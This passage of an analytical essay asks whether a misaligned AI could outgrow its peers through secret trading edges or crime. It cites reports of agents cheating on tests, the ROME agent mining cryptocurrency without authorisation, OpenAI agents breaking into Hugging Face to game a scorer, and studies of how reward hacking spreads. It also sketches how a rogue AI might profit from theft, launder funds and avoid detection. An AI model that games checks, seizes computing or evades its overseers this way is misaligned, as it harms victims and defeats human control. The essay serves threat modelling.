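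An agent that trades more heavily on an edge therefore risks revealing it sooner. Suppose an agent trades cautiously and earns $1 million a month from its edge, and each month there is a 2% chance that its trading gives the edge away. On average, it keeps the edge for 50 months and makes $50 million. If it trades five times as much and the risk also rises fivefold, it makes $5 million a month for an average of ten months, which is again $50 million. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance each month that a rival finds the edge independently.

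| Scale | Profit per month | Monthly risk from its own trading | Expected total with no rival searching | Expected total with rivals searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 2% | $50 million | $8 million |
| 5 | $5 million | 10% | $50 million | $26 million |
| 25 | $25 million | 50% | $50 million | $45 million |

If nobody else is searching, the agent loses only time by being cautious. But the agent does better to use the edge heavily if rivals may soon find it anyway. An agent with many capable peers therefore has a reason to make its money quickly, though in this example it can't expect more than $50 million from one edge, however fast it goes. The true limit would be lower because the table ignores how large orders move prices against the trader.

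Independent discovery is probably the biggest threat to a secret advantage if the AI's peers are copies of the same model, since copies tend to find the same edges at about the same time. The three-day estimate assumed a thousand rivals searching separately, but if one copy finds an edge in company reports within an hour, others working on the same problem may also need only about an hour. Each may keep its discovery secret and believe that nobody else has it until the profits fall.

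Shared training could also protect a secret, because copies of the same model may all overlook the same things. An agent that thinks differently from a popular model might keep an advantage for years while thousands of that model's copies search in the wrong places. A misaligned AI that differs from its peers only in its goals would not have this protection.

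## Does breaking the law give access to returns that others leave alone?

A misaligned AI that differs from its peers only in its goals has no special knowledge, but it may be willing to earn money in ways that they refuse. If 999 of the thousand agents won't handle stolen parts, the last one has that trade to itself. Premise 5, that the agents face the same limits, is then false, and the other agents may never enter the trade to compete with it.

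The less such an agent stands to lose if caught, the more it can expect to gain from breaking the law. Suppose an illegal scheme pays $40 and carries a 20% chance of getting caught. Someone who would lose $100 if caught can expect to make $20, which is $40 minus 20% of $100. If honest work also pays $20, that person gains nothing by choosing crime. An agent that would lose only $30 if caught can expect to make $34, which is 70% more than honest work pays.

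The extra $14 attracts other agents with just as little to lose. They compete for the same victims, so the scheme pays less and less, and entry stops when

payoff = honest pay + chance of being caught × loss if caught

For people who would lose $100, the scheme matches honest work at a payoff of $40, so it already pays them no more than honest work. For agents that would lose $30, the matching payoff is $26. If the payoff falls to $26, these agents expect $20 each, the same as from honest work, while anyone with $100 at stake expects only $6 and gives up. An agent willing to break the law is therefore like a seller with unusually low costs, who does well until others with the same low costs arrive.

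Falling prices for honest work would also lower illegal income. If competition among AI agents cut honest pay from $20 to $5, agents willing to break the law would keep joining the illegal scheme until it paid only $11.

### What an AI has to lose

An AI can't be sent to prison, and one with no legal identity has no licence or reputation to lose. If it runs as many copies, losing one may matter very little to it. But an AI that still works for a company could lose far more than a human thief, because if the company finds one copy stealing, it can retrain or shut down all of them.

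An AI that has grown rich also has more to lose. If the authorities would seize everything the agent owned if they caught it, an agent with $1,000 saved would expect to lose $160 by attempting the $40 scheme. Small crimes therefore appeal mainly to a poor agent, and a richer agent has to attempt larger crimes to make the risk worthwhile.

An agent that doubled its money with each crime, but had a 20% chance each time of losing everything, would have about a 1.2% chance of getting through twenty doublings. If a thousand misaligned agents tried this independently, about twelve would succeed. The real odds are probably much worse, because bigger thefts attract more attention and few victims have billions to steal. Still, even if each agent would probably fail, it isn't safe to assume that all of them would.

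### Easy fraud is overcrowded

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied similar reasoning to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their account passwords. They thought phishing paid badly because it takes little skill and almost no capital, so if it paid well, more people would take it up.

"A Profitless Endeavor: Phishing as Tragedy of the Commons" compares phishing to fishing in open waters. Fish stocks recover slowly, anyone can fish them, and each boat takes fish that others could have caught. Money that one phisher steals is likewise unavailable to the next, and victims become more careful after losing money. In both cases, more effort past a certain point reduces the total taken. Phishers keep joining until phishing pays no more per hour than their other options.

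The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which phishers who together work E thousand hours a month steal $(100 − E) per hour worked.

| What an hour is worth elsewhere | Hours worked per month | Stolen per hour | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20,000 | $80 | $1.6 million |
| $50 | 50,000 | $50 | $2.5 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $20 | $1.6 million |
| $5 | 95,000 | $5 | $475,000 |

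If a new tool lets some phishers work at a cost of $5 an hour instead of $20, they make an extra $15 an hour until others get the tool. After that, everyone again earns only enough to cover their costs, and total earnings fall by more than two-thirds. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that automation makes entry easier and lowers the return.

For an AI agent, the cost of an hour's work is mainly the price of computing, so mass fraud by AI agents could end up paying each of them very little. But in the table, when a crime is so difficult that an hour of it costs $80, cheaper tools at first increase the total stolen, so Herley and Florêncio's conclusion that easier crime means smaller losses applies only to crimes that are already crowded.

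Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year. They used studies that measured behaviour directly, which suggested that about 0.37% of the country's 165 million web users typed a password into a phishing site each year. They assumed that half of those users lost $200 each, the median loss in a survey. Other researchers had counted 113,000 participants in one underground market. Dividing the $61 million among those participants gives about $540 each a year.

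That estimate is probably too low, because a total depends on the average loss rather than the median. The same survey found an average of $886, which would raise the total to about $270 million and each participant's share to about $2,400. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the average because a few extreme answers could have produced it. By either estimate, most phishers in 2008 were not getting rich, though a few skilled ones may have been.

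The model allows for high returns when something keeps competitors out. English privateers who robbed Spanish and French ships between 1625 and 1630 made excess profits at first, because the work was dangerous and few people knew how much bullion Spain was shipping. Competition removed those profits within four years. The Klondike gold rush ended even sooner. News of the gold reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out within six months, and little gold remained by the summer of 1899.

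Four years is a long time for an AI that can copy itself, but its competitors would not need ships and could copy themselves too.

### How much criminals take in total

Nobody knows the total income from online crime very precisely, and official surveys can be badly wrong. Herley and Florêncio describe an American government survey of 4,917 adults that put losses from identity theft at $15.6 billion. The survey's researchers excluded one respondent's claim to have lost $485,000 because they judged it unreliable. Including it would have raised their national estimate to $27.9 billion.

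Blockchains provide better records of payments, but analysts still have to decide which payments are criminal. The Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* cites two estimates of the money that Chinese laundering networks have handled. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates over $16 billion for 2025, while its competitor TRM Labs estimates over $100 billion. Both figures measure money passing through the networks, not what any criminal earned. Even the larger figure is about a five-thousandth of the world's wealth.

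Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to count because victims usually notice and announce them. Reported thefts from 2021 to late October 2026 totaled $22.3 billion, according to Chainalysis figures in 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026). Investigators attribute about $13.2 billion of this to North Korea. That leaves roughly $9 billion stolen by everyone else in almost six years, or about $1.6 billion a year.

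### A few enormous thefts

The North Korean thefts look nothing like phishing. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts since 2017, five of which brought in $9.1 billion. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each. The largest took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI has also blamed North Korea for it. Roy's *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks* reports that the country had dismissed earlier accusations as "absurd slander".

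Most of the Binance money left within about 20 minutes. The thieves lost part of it soon afterwards, but TRM Labs calculated that they still held $2.4 billion in assets that no company could freeze. For an agent that started with $500,000, that would be a 4,800-fold gain, or about twelve doublings. As calculated earlier, an agent needs about 23 doublings to go from a billionth of the world's wealth to 1%. A single theft could therefore provide about half of those doublings in less than an hour.

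This is the most serious challenge so far to the claim that one AI could not quickly outgrow its peers. No legal trader or freelancer has made money nearly that fast. But growing from there to 1% of the world's wealth, about $5 trillion, would be far harder. The agent would need some 2,000 more thefts of the same size, and there are very few places from which anyone could steal billions at once.

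Smaller thieves steal much less. Decrypt's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $6 Billion in Crypto* reports that two attacks in April 2026 took $577 million. Both hit services in decentralised finance, or DeFi, where programs on a blockchain replace banks and exchanges. DefiLlama, a site that tracks such services, counted about 70 thefts from them between April and June, the most in any quarter, totalling $746 million. Excluding the two big attacks, the average theft was about $2.5 million.

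A record number of mostly small thefts is what we would expect from overcrowding. Herley and Florêncio warned that more activity doesn't necessarily mean crime is profitable, just as boats may stay at sea longer because fish are harder to find. But the number of thefts could also have risen because there were more DeFi services to rob, so this is only weak evidence for their view.

### Skill or willingness

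North Korea, the leading thief of cryptocurrency, has taken a growing share of the total stolen. If willingness to steal were all it took, new thieves should have reduced that share. According to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses*, TRM Labs attributed 22% of stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea in 2022, 39% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. By the end of October 2026, the figure for the year was 85%.

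The combined income of thieves other than North Korea seems to have barely changed. The Chainalysis figures in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) imply that they took about $1.4 billion in 2025, and TRM's figures imply about $1.3 billion for the first ten months of 2026. The comparison is rough because the two firms count differently, but the amount North Korea stole more than tripled over the same period. Skill and organisation evidently make a very large difference among people willing to steal.

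North Korea's hackers also have an advantage unrelated to skill, because they work for the government that would otherwise have to arrest them. They therefore lose little when investigators identify them, like those with $30 rather than $100 at stake in the opening example. An equally skilled hacker in a country that enforces its laws might decide not to steal at all. The figures don't separate the effect of skill from the effect of this protection.

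North Korea has also made money from ordinary work. Roy reports that its illegal schemes to place IT workers in jobs abroad brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. By breaking the law, the workers got jobs that sanctions would have denied them, but each job presumably paid about what it would pay anyone else. Willingness to break the law can, on its own, bring in a large total if enough people take part, without making any one of them rich.

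The biggest returns from breaking the law probably go to those who are both unusually skilled and willing to do it, because few are both. Most people who could steal from a well-defended exchange have good legal jobs. AI could make the combination much more common. Training a person to do difficult security work takyears and produces only one skilled person, who may be unwilling to steal. If a developer trains a model that is both highly skilled and willing to steal, every copy of the model will have the same skill and willingness.

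### Taking the inputs instead

An agent can also break the law to lower the cost of selling an ordinary product or service. For example, an agent with stolen computing could translate a contract for 30 cents in overheads while its rivals paid $2.30. It could keep about $2 per contract at the competitive price, and rivals that paid for their computing could not undercut it.

Cryptocurrency mining is a purer example of this. Miners use computers to maintain a blockchain and earn new coins in return. Anyone can join, so competition pushes their income down towards the cost of equipment and electricity. Miners who use other people's computers without permission avoid both costs.

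Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that ROME, an agent they were building, had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without authorisation or prompting. The attempt set off internal security alarms, and the team tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

The incident shows that an agent can arrive at this idea without instructions, but not that it wanted to become rich. It also shows why the income would be limited. Mining on $1,000 of stolen computing a day earns roughly $1,000 a day, regardless of the miner's skill, and the computers' owner has a good chance of noticing. Competition from honest miners wouldn't eliminate the profit margin, but if many agents mined on stolen computers, each would get a smaller share of the new coins.

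### Whether unlawful agents would be rare

In the opening example, the agent with $30 at stake keeps its $14 advantage only if few others are able and willing to join it. Human criminals already compete for illegal income, and many of them will use AI. It is uncertain how many AI agents would break the law without a criminal asking them to.

The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether agents cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free up storage space,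 deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
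| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance.

A model that is careless or dishonest enough to cheat on a task, for example by deleting a colleague's file to finish a job, may well refuse to rob an exchange, which is a serious crime that takes planning. A rate of 0.8% also means that copies of one model cheat in about one run in 125, not that eight agents in a thousand are cheats. An agent that broke the rules that rarely could hardly run a criminal business.

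Misconduct in tests can nevertheless affect the real world. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and, according to Faisal, were looking for ways to fool its automatic scorer. They broke into a real company to do better on a test, which suggests that an agent can break the law without caring about money.

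Agents may also cheat more when honest methods work poorly. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest option. If something similar holds for earning money, competition that eliminated honest profits would push more agents towards illegal income. This is speculative, because cheating in those games carried no risk of legal punishment.

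### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents received programming problems that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

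When they worked alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same model in teams with a shared record of the team's work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, that the teammate's code may show the agent a method that works, or both.

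The second explanation matters more for competition. Others can learn an illegal way of making money by watching it succeed. Anyone can see thefts on a public blockchain, although they may not be able to see the thief's method. If agents copied successful crimes as readily as they copied the forbidden code, a misaligned AI would soon have competitors in an illegal trade. This would slow its growth relative to other agents, but it would also lead to many more crimes.

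Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%.

Some results suggest that rule-breaking would not spread everywhere. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 responses broke the rule. When Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If most agents behaved like this, the few that broke the law would face less competition and could earn more. Well-behaved agents are good for potential victims in most ways, but unless some of them work on defence, they leave illegal income to those few.

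### Defenders as competitors

Law-abiding agents can compete with a thief by removing opportunities to steal. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is also useful to the software's owner. If both sides have equally good tools, better tools don't necessarily help the thief, as Grace argued about contests in which each side can invest.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Thieves can spend more looking for a flaw in one than honest searchers can if the theft would bring in more than the reward for reporting the flaw. Suppose a contract holds $1 million and has a flaw that would let a thief take everything. If each search costs $1,000 and all searchers are equally likely to find the flaw first, up to 1,000 thieves could search without expecting to lose money. If the owner offered a $100,000 reward, only 100 honest searchers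 could do the same.

The owner can do better by searching for flaws before putting any money into the contract. There is nothing to steal yet, so the owner can spend $100,000 on a hundred searches without racing anyone. These searches can be more thorough each year as AI gets cheaper. This helps much less with old programs that nobody maintains. Decrypt reports a theft of about $1.34 million from a program that its operators had already phased out.

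There is some evidence that better defence changes what thieves target. Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* reports that thieves moved from exploiting flaws in DeFi to attacking centralised exchanges as DeFi security improved. TRM Labs found that the biggest losses from 2023 to 2025 came increasingly from attacks on companies' own systems rather than from flaws in smart contracts, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea 'Behind' Over Half of 2025's $2.7bn Crypto Theft*. Defenders closed off some income, but thieves found larger sums elsewhere. This evidence doesn't show how much AI contributed.

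### Keeping the money

A thief also has to keep what it steals. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes a race between the thieves and the companies that issue some cryptocurrencies and can freeze them. The freezes began within about 54 minutes of the first money leaving Binance. In their hurry, the thieves exchanged $325 million for assets worth $285 million, losing about 12%.

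TRM Labs put the amount frozen at nearly $2.7 billion, about 42% of the total. If freezes took the same share of the $40 scheme, it would bring in about $23, and the agent with $30 at stake could expect only about $17, less than honest work would pay.

However, some assets have no issuer who could freeze them, and TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* notes that the operators of one widely used service would not block stolen funds. COIN360 reports that the security firm CertiK found thieves had laundered 86% of the funds from one large theft within a month.

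Even North Korea relies on others to launder stolen cryptocurrency. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) says the proceeds can pass through organised crime groups, human intermediaries and cash. Specialised networks now sell laundering as a service, according to Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026), and competition between them may keep their fees down. An AI could buy the service too, but it would have to trust criminals it could not sue or threaten very convincingly. It might avoid them by spending cryptocurrency directly, for example on computing, if it could find sellers who did not ask where the money came from.

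Police attention grows with the size of the theft. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea two days after the Binance theft. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI also published a list of the thieves' addresses and, with the Secret Service, urged companies to block transactions linked to them. A thief who takes $2.5 million is unlikely to draw the same response.

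North Korea can put up with this attention because it has territory, an army and a government that will not hand anyone over. A misaligned AI that stole billions would have none of these unless a state chose to shelter it. It would run on computers that somebody owns, and if investigators traced it to those computers, the owner could switch them off. A theft large enough to put an AI far ahead of its peers would give governments and companies a strong reason to look for the AI responsible.
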